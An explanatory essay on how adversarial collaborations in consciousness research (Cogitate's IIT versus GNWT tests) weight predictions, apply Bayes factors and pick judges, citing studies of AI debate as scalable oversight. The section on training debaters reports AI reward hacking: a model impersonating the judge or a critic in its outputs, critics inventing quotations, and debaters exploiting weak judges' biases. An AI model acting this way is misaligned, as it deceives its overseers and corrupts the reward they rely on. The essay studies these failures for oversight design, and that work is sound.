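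### How Cogitate weighted its tests

Before they saw any results, Cogitate's theorists settled some questions about which predictions would be decisive and how much each would count. Ferrante and colleagues explain that the team weighted each prediction by how central it was to the theory and how well the available methods could test it, and called the most important ones critical.

| Test | For IIT | For GNWT |
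|---|---|---|
| Which areas carry information about the image | Not critical | Critical |
| How long activity lasts | Critical | Critical |
| How long information about the image lasts | Critical | Not critical |
| Which areas synchronise | Critical | Critical |

The duration of information was critical only for IIT because GNWT's supporters expected information about the image to return briefly when the image disappeared, and such a brief return would be hard to detect reliably. The sides therefore agreed to judge GNWT mainly on the strength of the activity.

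The team also gave the recording methods different weights. IIT's supporters had predicted that adding prefrontal signals would not improve decoding, and with the electrodes and MEG it didn't. With fMRI, accuracy rose by 1.2%, but only with one of two ways of combining the signals, and the team had classed that version of the test as non-critical. The rise is probably meaningless, but an opponent of IIT could present it as strong evidence to a judge who didn't know how the tests were ranked.

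The pass rules were another form of weighting. GNWT would pass the content test only if the prefrontal cortex held information about category for at least one pair of categories, and about orientation for at least one category. A test is easier to pass when one success among several analyses is enough. If a theory is false and each of four independent analyses has a 5% chance of a spurious success, the chance of at least one is about 19%. Requiring more than one result makes the test harder to pass. If a theory is true and each of two independent analyses has an 80% chance of finding the effect, both will succeed only 64% of the time.

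Ferrante and colleagues describe their rule in two ways that don't quite match. When they introduce the content test, they say a theory fails unless the team can decode both category and orientation. In their discussion, they call the approach lenient and say evidence for any one feature, "category or orientation", was enough to rule out failure. Because prefrontal signals clearly revealed category but not orientation, GNWT fails under the first wording but not the second. In its summary chart, the consortium treats the orientation result as inconclusive and the prediction as partly supported.

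Lenient scoring also hides the difference between partial and full success. IIT passed the timing test even though information about face orientation faded, and it would have received the same pass if information about every feature had lasted.

Melloni and colleagues had planned a grade between pass and fail for negative results that might only reflect the limits of a method. They also expected the two experiments together to show how likely the data were under each theory's predictions, but the published paper has no such figure. Ferrante and colleagues want a formal method for combining results that takes account of how central a prediction is, how much error the measurements contain and how consistent the results are across samples. In 2024, Melloni and two coauthors proposed one tool for judging centrality, the Measure Centrality Index, which rates how important a measurement is to a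 theory. *No Support Beyond Reach* (2026) presents a second version of the index for adversarial comparisons. Besides a rating of importance, the judge needs to know whether rival theorists expected the same result.

### Credit for a non-critical prediction

The weight people give a prediction can change after the results are known. IIT's supporters had agreed that its prediction about content was non-critical, but Boly, Koch and Tononi list it first among the results that support IIT in their reply to Cogitate.

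They also state it more strongly than the main paper does, adding that decoding from the prefrontal cortex should often fail. Several results fit that addition, including the failure to decode orientation there.

A judge should give a theory credit for a successful prediction even if a failure would have hardly hurt it. Suppose a theory's supporters give a result a 50% chance and their rivals give it 5%. If the result appears, it favours the supporters by a factor of 10. If it doesn't, its absence favours the rivals by a factor of only 1.9.

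IIT's supporters made no such risky prediction, because GNWT's supporters also expected the back of the brain to carry detailed information about images and prefrontal signals to add nothing. GNWT's supporters were surprised, however, that information about orientation was missing from the prefrontal cortex. This result counts against GNWT, but it supports IIT over other theories only if supporters of those theories expected something different.

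### When several theories share a prediction

Some theories Cogitate left out make the same predictions as the two it tested. In some higher-order theories, the prefrontal cortex supplies the content of visual experience, so Ferrante and colleagues count the missing orientation information against those theories as well as GNWT. That result does not count against higher-order theories in which the prefrontal cortex only makes content held in visual areas conscious. Supporters of recurrent processing theory, who think feedback within sensory cortex is enough for consciousness, share IIT's prediction about posterior cortex.

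Suppose a judge starts by giving 25% each to GNWT, a higher-order theory with prefrontal content, IIT and recurrent processing theory, and that the missing orientation information had a probability of 0.2 under each of the first two and 0.8 under each of the others. After the result, GNWT and the higher-order theory have 10% each, and IIT and recurrent processing theory have 40% each. The theories within each pair are still equally likely. In a debate between GNWT and IIT alone, starting from 50% each, the same result would take IIT to 80%, twice as high only because the other two theories were left out.

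*Beyond Cortical Signatures* concludes that an adversarial test "punishes a class of prediction" and not a theory. The review also looks for topics that experimenters have neglected, such as emotional content. Even on its most permissive count, only 6 of 57 experiments used content that people experience as good or bad. Researchers could already vary emotional content and conflict between actions in one experiment, but the result would not separate theories whose supporters have said nothing about either. An AI debater could easily claim such a result for its side by working out afterwards what its theory "would have" predicted.

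The judge should therefore ask who else made a prediction before giving anyone credit for it. In Cogitate, the synchrony prediction was the most distinctive one for IIT, so testing it should have given the judge the most evidence about that theory. But sparse electrode coverage affected that test the most.

### Bayesian adversarial collaboration

Some theorists would give up the hope that a single experiment can decide between theories. Negro (2024), in *(Dis)confirming theories of consciousness and their predictions*, rejects the idea that adversarial collaborations supply crucial experiments, which confirm one theory and eliminate its rival at a stroke. Corcoran, Hohwy and Friston (2023), in *Accelerating Scientific Progress Through Bayesian Adversarial Collaboration*, propose treating each study as a contribution to a running total. The method works roughly as follows:

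1. For each theory, the researchers build a statistical model of the experiment. The theory's predictions determine which effects the model treats as likely before the data arrive.
2. They fit every model to the data and calculate its evidence, which is the probability that the model gave to the data that actually appeared.
3. They divide the evidence for one model by the evidence for another to get a Bayes factor.
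4. They repeat this for each experiment and add up the logarithms of the Bayes factors.

In symbols, the evidence for a theory *T* is

p(data | *T*) = ∫ p(data | *θ*) p(*θ* | *T*) d*θ*

where *θ* is the size of the effect and p(*θ* | *T*) says how likely each size is if the theory is true. Because this is an average over every size that the theory allows, a vague theory loses some probability to effects that never appear. The Bayes factor then changes a reader's opinion:

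new odds = Bayes factor × old odds

Two readers who start with different odds can accept the same Bayes factor and still end up with different beliefs. If a result has a Bayes factor of 9 against GNWT, someone who gave the theory a 90% probability beforehand would now give it 50%, while someone who began at 50% would give it 10%. A debate could report the Bayes factor and let readers apply it to their own starting odds.

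These factors compare one theory with the other, whereas most of the Bayes factors in Cogitate's paper compare the presence of an effect with its absence. For example, the paper reports a factor of about 19,400 against any improvement from prefrontal signals, but both camps had predicted no improvement, so the factor between the theories is close to 1.

A weak study can still add to the total evidence, and nobody has to declare a theory refuted. The sum is only valid, though, if the results are independent once we assume a particular theory. Cogitate found no offset response in either the strength of prefrontal activity or the information it carried, but both findings come from largely the same patients' electrodes. Counting them as two separate failed predictions would exaggerate the evidence.

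Another method, described in *Quantifying empirical support for theories of consciousness*, also draws on Bayesian ideas but starts from the evidence that supporters have already gathered for each theory. Morey and colleagues (2016) argue for Bayes factors in the *Journal of Mathematical Psychology*, but accept that other measures of evidence may also be suitable.

### The blind-spot experiment

The Intrepid consortium plans to use the Bayesian method for all its experiments on IIT, neurorepresentationalism and active inference. One experiment concerns the blind spot, the patch without light receptors where the optic nerve leaves each eye. The part of visual cortex that represents this patch gets no direct input from that eye. IIT ties the experience of space to the brain's wiring, and there is less visual cortex for the blind spot, so IIT's supporters think people may experience less space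 there. Supporters of the other two theories think the brain's model of the world will correct for most or all of the difference.

*Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* describes three tasks, each with 32 participants, at laboratories in Glasgow and Toronto. In one task, participants wear red and green glasses so that each eye can receive a different image. They see two pairs of dots and say which pair has the smaller gap. The dots in one pair may be on opposite sides of the blind spot, and the computer adjusts the gap in the other pair after each answer. The researchers then repeat the test through the other eye, which can see that location normally. The dots stay clear of the blind spot's edge, because the brain fills in the missing patch when something touches the edge. In the other tasks, participants match the sizes of circles and judge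 which way a moving dot's path curves.

The researchers will measure bias, meaning whether distances look shorter across the blind spot, and precision, meaning how consistent people's judgements are. The theorists rated their confidence in each prediction:

| Measure | IIT | Neurorepresentationalism | Active inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance, blind-spot eye | Shorter (medium) | Same or slightly shorter (high) | Same (medium) |
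| Precision, blind-spot eye | Lower (medium) | Same or lower (medium) | Lower (medium) |
| Distance, other eye | Shorter (low) | Same (medium) | Same (high) |
| Precision, other eye | Same (medium) | Same (medium) | Same (medium) |

Only the predictions about distance separate the theories clearly. All three camps accept that precision may fall for the blind-spot eye, and all expect no change for the other eye. IIT's supporters took their prediction about precision from signal detection theory, a general account of how people make uncertain judgements, so a success there should add almost no support for IIT.

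The confidence ratings are useful but easy to misread. Supporters of neurorepresentationalism are highly confident in their distance prediction partly because it covers two outcomes. In a Bayesian analysis they would have to divide their probability between "same" and "slightly shorter", so either result would support their theory less than it would support one that had predicted only that result.

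A more serious difficulty is that the theorists predicted the direction of each effect but not its size, as the protocol acknowledges. Suppose distances across the blind spot look 2% shorter, with a standard error of 1 percentage point, and we compare IIT with a theory that predicts no distortion. If every shrinkage from 0 to 5% is equally likely under IIT, the data favour IIT by 3.6 to 1. If the range is 0 to 30%, the same data favour no distortion by 1.7 to 1, because most of the probability under IIT is then on effects much larger than the one observed. IIT's supporters have not specified a range in the protocol, and their choice could reverse the result.

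Neurorepresentationalism has a similar problem. Its supporters call a distortion modest if it just reaches statistical significance. But significance depends on the number of participants as well as effect size, so with enough participants, an effect of almost any size could count as "modest". The team should turn all these words into numbers before anyone sees the results, or report how the Bayes factors change across a reasonable range of values.

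The method also ranks the theories when all of them are wrong. For example, distances might look longer across the blind spot, which nobody predicted. A model that allowed for no change could then beat one that allowed only for shrinkage. The researchers say they would use an unexpected result to refine the theories.

They expected results by the end of 2025, but recruitment was still incomplete when the protocol was published in January 2026, and no results seem to have appeared by early December. The theorists have at least compared their positions in a joint review, *Integrated information and predictive processing theories of consciousness* (Corcoran, Haun and colleagues, 2025).

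### The missing offset response as a Bayes factor

Cogitate's missing offset response is simpler to work through, because the response was either there or not. Suppose that on a rival theory the probability of finding no response is 0.9. If GNWT's supporters had firmly predicted a response, they might have given its absence a probability of 0.1. The Bayes factor against GNWT would be

0.9 / 0.1 = 9

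If they had hedged, and given its absence a probability of 0.6, it would be

0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5

A judge who started at 50–50 would give GNWT a 10% probability in the first case and 40% in the second, even though the recordings are identical. The two sides now disagree about the likelihoods, which are the probabilities of the result under each theory.

This may look like the old argument with decimals added, but a supporter who says 0.6 has to explain where the number comes from. GNWT's supporters have at times said that the response depends on people noticing that the image has gone. If so,

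probability of no response = *n* × 0.1 + (1 − *n*) × 0.9

where *n* is the probability that participants noticed, and GNWT's supporters expect the same as their rivals if they did not.

| Probability that participants noticed | Probability of no response on GNWT | Bayes factor against GNWT |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.10 | 9 |
| 95% | 0.14 | 6.4 |
| 70% | 0.34 | 2.6 |
| 37.5% | 0.60 | 1.5 |
| 0% | 0.90 | 1 |

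Someone who says 0.6 for this reason must believe that participants probably did not notice the image disappear. Researchers can test that belief, and the table shows how much the result would matter.

Hedging before the experiment also reduces the credit supporters get if their prediction comes true. Had a response appeared, the firm prediction would have favoured GNWT by 9 to 1, and the hedged one by only 4 to 1. Once everyone knows there was no response, supporters can hedge without giving up any credit, so the calculation is reliable only if they recorded their likelihoods before the experiment.

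The rival's 0.9 needs checking too, because the result counts less against GNWT if IIT didn't firmly predict it either. IIT's supporters made no firm prediction about the prefrontal cortex when an image disappears, and they accept that it may respond to changes in general, for reasons unrelated to consciousness. If they put the chance of no response at 0.5, the factor against a firm GNWT prediction falls from 9 to 5. With the hedged GNWT prediction, the result would slightly favour GNWT, by 1.2 to 1.

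### Who should set the weights?

In these terms, giving a result little weight means giving it a Bayes factor close to 1. A peripheral prediction usually has one already, because the theory could be true even if the prediction fails. An organiser who also multiplied the result by a low "centrality score" would discount it twice. The real choice is whose likelihoods to use. Here are some invented Bayes factors for three of Cogitate's results, with numbers above 1 counting against GNWT and in favour of IIT:

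| Result | IIT's supporters | Neutral panel | GNWT's supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| No orientation information in prefrontal cortex | 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| No offset response | 9 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| Exploratory link between prefrontal and visual areas | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Combined, if independent | 36 | 4.3 | 0.75 |
| Probability of IIT, starting from 50–50 | 97% | 81% | 43% |

Acting alone, an organiser could set the weights before the debate. This is simple, and neither debater can argue for different weights after seeing the results. But it gives the organiser great power over the verdict. No weighting is neutral, not even counting every test equally, as the audience did with Cogitate's red and green chart.

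The supporters of each theory know best which predictions follow from its core, but they also have an incentive to call their safest predictions central. The organiser could give each side 100 points to divide among its predictions, so that neither side can call all of its predictions peripheral. A prediction would gain its points if it succeeded and lose the same number if it failed. Each side should also say how likely it thinks the other's predicted results are. If both sides expect a result, it earns no points, however many were assigned to it.

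Neutral experts have less reason to protect a theory than its proponents do. But specialists in a small field often have allegiances, and a panel can share a mistaken assumption without anyone noticing. The organiser should collect the experts' likelihoods separately, before any discussion, and publish the spread, because an average of 0.1 and 0.9 would hide the disagreement.

Reporting a verdict for each set of weights is usually the best option. It shows whether the dispute about weights matters, and an AI judge can repeat the calculation in seconds. If the same theory won under all three sets, the sides could stop arguing about the weights. However, training an AI debater requires a single reward. The organiser could base that reward on the panel's weights, fixed beforehand, and still publish the other verdicts.

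In the example the columns give different verdicts, so the judge should report that the verdict depends on the weights and say which ones. The two camps' combined factors differ 48-fold. The offset response accounts for a factor of 6, the exploratory link for 3 and orientation for about 2.7. Finding out whether people notice the image disappear would therefore bring the verdicts closer together than settling either of the other two disagreements.

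## Choosing the judge: evidence from questions with known answers

Once an organiser has fixed the predictions and their weights, a judge has to read the debate and apply them. Experimenters have tested laypeople, AI models and panels as judges by counting how often each reached the known answer. None of the studies below used specialists, which is a serious gap for a field like consciousness research, where most specialists have already taken sides.

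### How much the hidden story helped

In the story experiments by Michael and colleagues, judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar test with language models as the debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 60% without help, while weaker AI judges scored 76% and 48%. More persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, but more persuasive consultants made them less accurate.

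Part of that last contrast came from a gullible judge. According to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the AI judge sided with the consultant about 90% of the time, whichever answer the consultant defended. The speaker's group later trained a better-calibrated judge, whose accuracy still rose as the debaters improved.

All these judges lacked a text that the debaters had. When a debater quotes the decisive passage, such a judge may need little skill at weighing arguments to benefit from it. Earlier experiments, in which judges could skim the story and debates lasted only one or two turns, found no gain. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* then tested debate on mathematics, coding, logic and other tasks with no hidden text. Debate did not consistently beat letting the weak judge answer alone, and could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters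 or was the same model. Much of the early gain probably came from debaters finding evidence for the judge, though the studies differ too much to estimate the share.

Debaters can help a judge who has never read Cogitate's preregistration by quoting the clause on the offset response, much as they can help a judge who has not read the story being debated. The evidence for debate is much weaker when the judge has read everything and still can't decide what the missing response means.

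### Laypeople with strong beliefs

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested whether debate helps people who already hold firm views. The judges were 34 people who accepted mainstream science on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. They assessed 121 claims that experts had checked against journal articles, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical ones. In each debate, two copies of GPT-4o argued for three rounds, and the judge could question them after each round. The study ran 448 sessions of debate and 448 of consultancy.

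| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

The abstract emphasises debate's 15-point advantage over consultancy among mainstream judges, but about half of that gap arose because consultancy made those judges less accurate. Debate raised accuracy by about seven points among both mainstream and sceptical judges. Among sceptics, its lead over consultancy was 4.7 points, which could easily be due to chance.

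The comparison also has a flaw that favours debate. The team ran the consultancy sessions first, then chose 51 of the 68 judges for the debates, preferring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges therefore had more practice and may have been better at weighing two arguments, although they knew little more at the outset, as their initial scores show. The later version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds human judgements of climate claims and reports that debate led by 4–10% across the two subjects. Debate's lead on COVID-19 was about 10 points, so its lead on climate was presumably smaller.

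In the study by Rahman and colleagues, consultancy's weakness was clearest among people who started with the right answer and then met a consultant arguing for the wrong one. Only 49% of them still had it right at the end. The results for people who started out wrong are more relevant to using committed specialists as judges, because a partisan specialist most resembles the firm believers in that group. Debate corrected 62% of those with low confidence in their answer, 50% of those with moderate confidence and 33% of those with high confidence. Consultancy corrected 42% of the high-confidence group, although the difference from debate was not statistically significant.

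### People and AI models compared

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, by Carro, Mester and colleagues, is the largest recent comparison of human and AI judges. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, on ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about. They also asked each judge a general question about the subject, so that roughly half began with a false belief that made the false statement more attractive. For example, someone who thinks supersonic aircraft have never existed will tend to be wrong about American policy on them in the 1970s.

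Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair, with three statements of up to 100 words each. Each of the 507 non-expert participants judged only one debate or consultancy. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after a consultancy.

The gain in accuracy overstates how much the debate helped. Those judges started below 50%, so their accuracy would have risen by almost nine points even if the debate had only confused them into guessing at random. A better test is whether they finished above 50%, and at 57.6% they were only modestly above it. When the researchers pooled these judges with others who read a debate before discussing it in a group, accuracy after the debate was 61.3%, which makes a real benefit more likely. Another group answered a question on a related topic that the debate had not covered and scored 58.4%, with a margin of error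 that included 50%.

The AI judges began far ahead. These are the results for models that received no instructions about what to believe:

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. The paper's title is accurate about correction, but it could easily be read as saying that people make better judges, and five of the six models in the table finished at least 20 points ahead of the people. The models had probably learned the relevant facts in training, as Carro and colleagues acknowledge, which left debate little to add. No model can have learned the answer to an open question in training, so neither the high scores nor the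 small gains are much evidence of how an AI model would judge a dispute over consciousness.

The researchers also instructed some AI judges to hold a true or false general belief. Most judges with a false belief stayed wrong. Debate raised their accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2% when the judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro, but lowered it from 16.7% to 5.6% when the judge was GPT-5.2. These results may not show how an AI model committed to GNWT would behave, because the researchers told the judges both to answer from the assigned point of view and to change their minds if the arguments were strong enough. A judge that kept its original answer may just have been following the first instruction.

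Rahman and colleagues had a more encouraging result with AI judges. GPT-4o without special instructions was right 69.8% of the time after a debate, about the same as people. When they gave it the age, politics and beliefs of one of their human judges, it was right 78.5% of the time. Carro and colleagues found no such advantage. Their models with assigned beliefs were about as accurate as people. Until someone explains why the results differ, giving an AI judge a person's profile is not a dependable way to improve its accuracy.

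### When an AI judge benefits from a critic

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* explains some of these mixed results. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal paired five strong debaters with weaker judges on coding problems and visual logic puzzles, where the judge could see the whole task. One model proposed an answer, and a critic said whether it agreed. In the comparison, the proposer argued alone. Adding the critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of the five pairs, by 7 to 16 points on a scale that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect answers. Most of the improvement came from judges accepting fewer wrong answers.

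In all three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge treated what the critic said as a claim to check. In one of the failed pairs, 67–82% of the judge's correct verdicts rested on its own checking when it had no critic, but only 16–31% did when it had one. The judge had started summarising the critic's opinion instead of testing it. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, as the researchers say, but the explanation fits what they saw in the transcripts.

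This is a reason to make an AI judge in the offset dispute rerun the analysis of the recordings itself. The judge can rely only on the debaters' testimony to decide how much the failure should count against GNWT, and critics didn't help in that condition.

Debate is even more dangerous when both sides are wrong. In another experiment on coding problems, Elasky and Nakasako had two debaters each write and defend a solution. When both solutions were wrong, the judge's verdict was correct 11% of the time after a debate and 62% after consultancy. Elasky and Nakasako suggest that a judge who watches two confident opponents answer each other's objections concludes that one of them must be right. GNWT and IIT could both be false, so this result is a strong reason not to ask a judge which one wins. The judge could instead assess one claim at a time, such as "the electrodes could have detected an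 offset response", with a critic who is free to agree.

Zhou (2026) argues in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* that a model's verdict on an answer it has been shown does not indicate whether the answer is correct, and that training against such verdicts therefore rewards something other than correctness.

### Training debaters to win

Irving and colleagues intended debate as a training method that rewards a model for convincing the judge. The model may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of getting better at the task, which is called reward hacking. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether an opponent prevents this in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), where an AI judge supplies the reward. They used competition-style mathematics problems with known answers, which they hid from the judge and used only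 for measurement.

The training ran as follows:

1. One copy of the model, Alice, writes a solution.
2. Another copy, Bob, reads the solution and writes a short critique.
3. A weaker judge reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct.
4. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob receives the rest. If six of the eight votes favour Alice, she gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25.

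Training strengthens whatever earned each of them a reward, while the judge never changes. In the comparison, Alice trained alone.

Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. She learned to add comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and did so in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With Bob, the judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones stayed about the same for much longer, and Alice kept the accuracy she had gained.

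Alice's best accuracy was 74.7% with Bob and 72.6% without him. Training directly on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45

The difference is only two points, and Kenton and colleagues reasonably emphasize how long the gain lasted more than its size. Without an answer key, developers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they don't know when to stop training. A method that stays at its peak accuracy is therefore more useful to them than one that reaches the same accuracy only briefly.

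This success depended on a word limit. In early runs without one, Bob's critiques grew longer until he won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards long answers. A limit of up to 150 words stopped this but left Bob less room to explain subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues think training with debate will probably teach models to exploit the judge unless someone restricts the players.

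The judge's strength mattered too. When the researchers turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its replies to fewer than 50 words, Bob began to bluff, often inventing quotations from Alice's solution. Allowing Alice a rebuttal partly made up for the judge's weakness, although the rebuttals also became more aggressive, with bold type and accusations. In another test, the researchers rewarded Bob for convincing the judge of the truth, whether or not Alice was right. He improved only slowly, even though he could learn to recognise correct solutions when that was his only job, so persuading a weak judge of the truth is evidently a different skill from knowing it.

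A concurrent study by Wells and colleagues also trained debaters on mathematics. Accuracy rose, but the critic increasingly fooled the judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference to the other study's easier problems, most of which its model could solve before training. They may be right, but the two studies' results conflict, so it is too early to treat debate as a proven defence.

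The researchers could see Alice's accuracy decline only because they had the answers. A developer who trained models to debate consciousness would see only the reward, and a rising reward could mean that the models were arguing better or that they were getting better at tricking the judge. Kenton and colleagues say the most critical open question about their method is whether it transfers to questions without checkable answers. An organiser who runs a single debate with existing models avoids most of this problem, but can recreate it by generating many versions of an argument and keeping the one that a test judge finds most convincing.

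### Laypeople, specialists, AI models and panels

Laypeople are defensible judges for questions that a document or a simple check can settle. Debate improved their accuracy in both recent studies, even when they started with strong opinions, and they have no reputation at stake in consciousness research. But they were still wrong about 30–40% of the time on factual claims with published answers. Disputes about electrode coverage or gamma-band synchrony are harder, and a layperson may not be able to tell which technical objections matter.

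A specialist could check the debaters' claims and would be harder to bluff. We don't know whether that advantage outweighs allegiance to a theory, because the experiments deliberately used judges who knew less than the debaters. The results for highly confident judges are a reason for caution, but those judges were laypeople, not experts who could check a claim for themselves. A sensible compromise is to recruit specialists in the method who have no stake in the theory, such as people who record from electrodes to study epilepsy. Committed theorists could still judge if the organiser chose them from both camps and published their verdicts separately. If supporters of GNWT and IIT independently give the same verdict on whether the recordings met the criterion, allegiance can't easily explain their agreement.

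An AI judge can reread every document, repeat an analysis and judge the same debate hundreds of times, which no person will do. Its main disadvantage in a partisan field is that it learned about the field from partisans. If one camp has published more or written more confidently, the model may favour that camp before the debate begins. The organiser can measure this by asking the judge for a probability before the first statement, as Carro and colleagues did with people and models.

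Panels help when their members make different mistakes. If three judges are each right with probability *p*, and their errors are independent, the chance that the majority is right is

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

If three judges are each right 60% of the time and make mistakes independently, their majority is right about 65% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 35% of the time, so a panel of people who share a misconception does worse than one of its members. If all three always make the same mistakes, the panel is as accurate as a single judge.

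The experimental results are broadly consistent with this arithmetic. When Carro and colleagues combined the votes of small groups of people, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident judges produced 65.3%, the best human result in the study. These figures come from reanalysing other groups' answers, not from a separate experiment. Discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

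Discussion reduced accuracy more among AI judges. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority tended to give in to the majority, somewhat more often when they were right than when they were wrong. Requiring a consensus made this worse. Accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9% in panels where most judges had been given the true belief. Discussion helped only panels that mixed models, raising accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in those with seven members. The judges in these mixed panels also had different invented personalities, so the study can't show which kind of variety helped. Increasing a panel from three judges to seven made no reliable difference.

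An organiser should therefore collect votes before the judges talk, and choose judges who differ from one another rather than just adding more. Weighting votes by confidence is riskier when the judges are partisan specialists. It worked with laypeople because the more confident ones were more often right, but in a theoretical dispute the most confident people may just be the most committed. A confidence-weighted panel of one zealous supporter of IIT and two hesitant neutrals could adopt the supporter's verdict.

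### Turns, questions and quotations

In sequential debates, the second speaker can answer the first immediately, but the first must wait until the next turn to reply. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), an earlier study by members of Carro and colleagues' group, used subjective questions and found signs that judges favour the second speaker. Carro and colleagues therefore had both debaters write at the same time and showed each debate in both orders. In Rahman and colleagues' study, GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge also depended on whether the debater with the right answer spoke first, although a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, was less sensitive to order.

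This order bias doesn't seem specific to questions with known answers, so the same precaution should apply to unsettled disputes. Both debaters can write each round without seeing the other's statement, and half the judges can read the statements in reverse order. An AI judge can read them in both orders, and if its verdict changes, the organiser should record no verdict. Partisan specialists need the same precaution, though who is speaking may influence them more than the order. Removing names and affiliations would help only a little, because anyone in the field would still recognise whose arguments they were.

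Extra rounds are harder to justify. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found that the critic's first statement accounted for the whole benefit, and that rebuttals changed almost no verdicts. Kenton and colleagues found that a rebuttal helped their weakened judge but not their normal one. In an open dispute, however, debaters may need a reply for something these tasks didn't require, such as stating the condition under which a prediction holds, so it is reasonable to allow each side one.

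The case for letting the judge ask questions rests more on common sense than on evidence. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found no significant effect on accuracy in preliminary tests and dropped the feature, noting that Khan and colleagues had found much the same. Rahman and colleagues allowed questions in every session, so their results can't show whether questions helped. But the judge of a coding problem already has everything needed to settle it, whereas the judge of the offset dispute may need to ask a GNWT debater how many milliseconds "sustained" means, or whether the debater accepts the preregistered window.

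The judge's questions can also reveal the judge's beliefs, which helps a debater tailor the argument. This did not visibly reduce accuracy in the tests by Rahman and colleagues, where AI judges with assigned biographies were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew the biography and 77.3% when they didn't. If the judge is a partisan specialist, both debaters will know the judge's views anyway. Limiting questions to requests for a number, a source or a definition would keep the judge from joining the argument.

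The evidence for verifying quotations is stronger, though no experiment here tested this in isolation. Bob's invented quotations show what can happen when the judge is weak and nobody checks. Software can compare a quotation with its source instantly, so an organiser has no good reason to skip the check.

A genuine quotation can still mislead. Rahman and colleagues gave their debaters real web pages supporting both true and false claims, and a debater could cite either. The software would also accept a word-for-word quotation of Cogitate's abstract on synchronisation, which leaves out that the finding was exploratory. The judge therefore needs to see the surrounding passage and the document's date, and to know whether the result was preregistered or exploratory. This context matters even more when specialists are partisans, because their published replies are advocacy, and quoting one proves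 only what its authors said.

### Testing a judge before the debate

Before using a procedure on an open question, an organiser needs some idea of how often it goes wrong. Only questions with known answers can supply that error rate, so these experiments are useful even if they seem far removed from real disputes. Doctors similarly try a diagnostic test on patients whose condition they already know before relying on it for anyone else. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal describe their coding and logic tasks as calibrated testbeds, not as the purpose of debate. They recommend an audit before each new use to find out whether the critic is better than the judge and whether the judge checks what the critic says.

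Testing judges on questions with known answers is more useful for rejecting them than for approving them. A judge who can be talked out of right answers on known questions should not decide an open one. But a judge who does well may have remembered the answers, or may be good at mathematics and poor at neuroscience. The test also needs about 200 questions to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a judge who is right 60% of the time from one who is guessing. Few people will judge that many debates, though an AI model can do it in an afternoon.

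The questions should resemble the branches of the dispute as closely as possible. To test judges on the offset recordings, an organiser could copy an existing data set several times and plant an error in half of the copies, perhaps by shifting a time window or mislabelling some electrodes. The debaters would then argue over whether each analysis was sound. Because the errors are new, no judge could know the answers from training or the literature.

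The same method could measure a partisan specialist's bias. Half of the planted errors should make the results look better for GNWT and half better for IIT. If a supporter of IIT catches 80% of the errors that help GNWT but only 50% of those that help IIT, the organiser knows roughly how far to trust that person's verdict for either theory, and can pair them with a judge who has the opposite bias.

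Planted errors can test how well a judge recognises an unsound analysis, and old documents with clear conditions can test how well a judge reads what a theory's supporters agreed to. Neither can test a judgement about how much the missing offset response should count against GNWT, because nobody knows the right weight. A judge's test score should be published separately for each branch of the debate, with the branch about that weight marked as untested.

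## Telling an informed judge from a persuaded one

An organiser can examine how a judge decided how much the missing offset response should count against GNWT, even though nobody can score the verdict itself. Suppose the judge's confidence in GNWT falls from 50% to 20% during the debate. The debate persuaded the judge, but the change could have come from the evidence, the length of the statements or the skill of the model arguing for IIT.

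Any judge who changes their mind has been persuaded, but an informed judge has done so for reasons that bear on the question and can say what would change their mind back. An informed judge might say, "None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the agreed response, although 123 responded when the image appeared. I would change my mind back if most participants turned out not to have noticed the image disappear." A judge who says only that the case against GNWT was more thorough may only have been persuaded.

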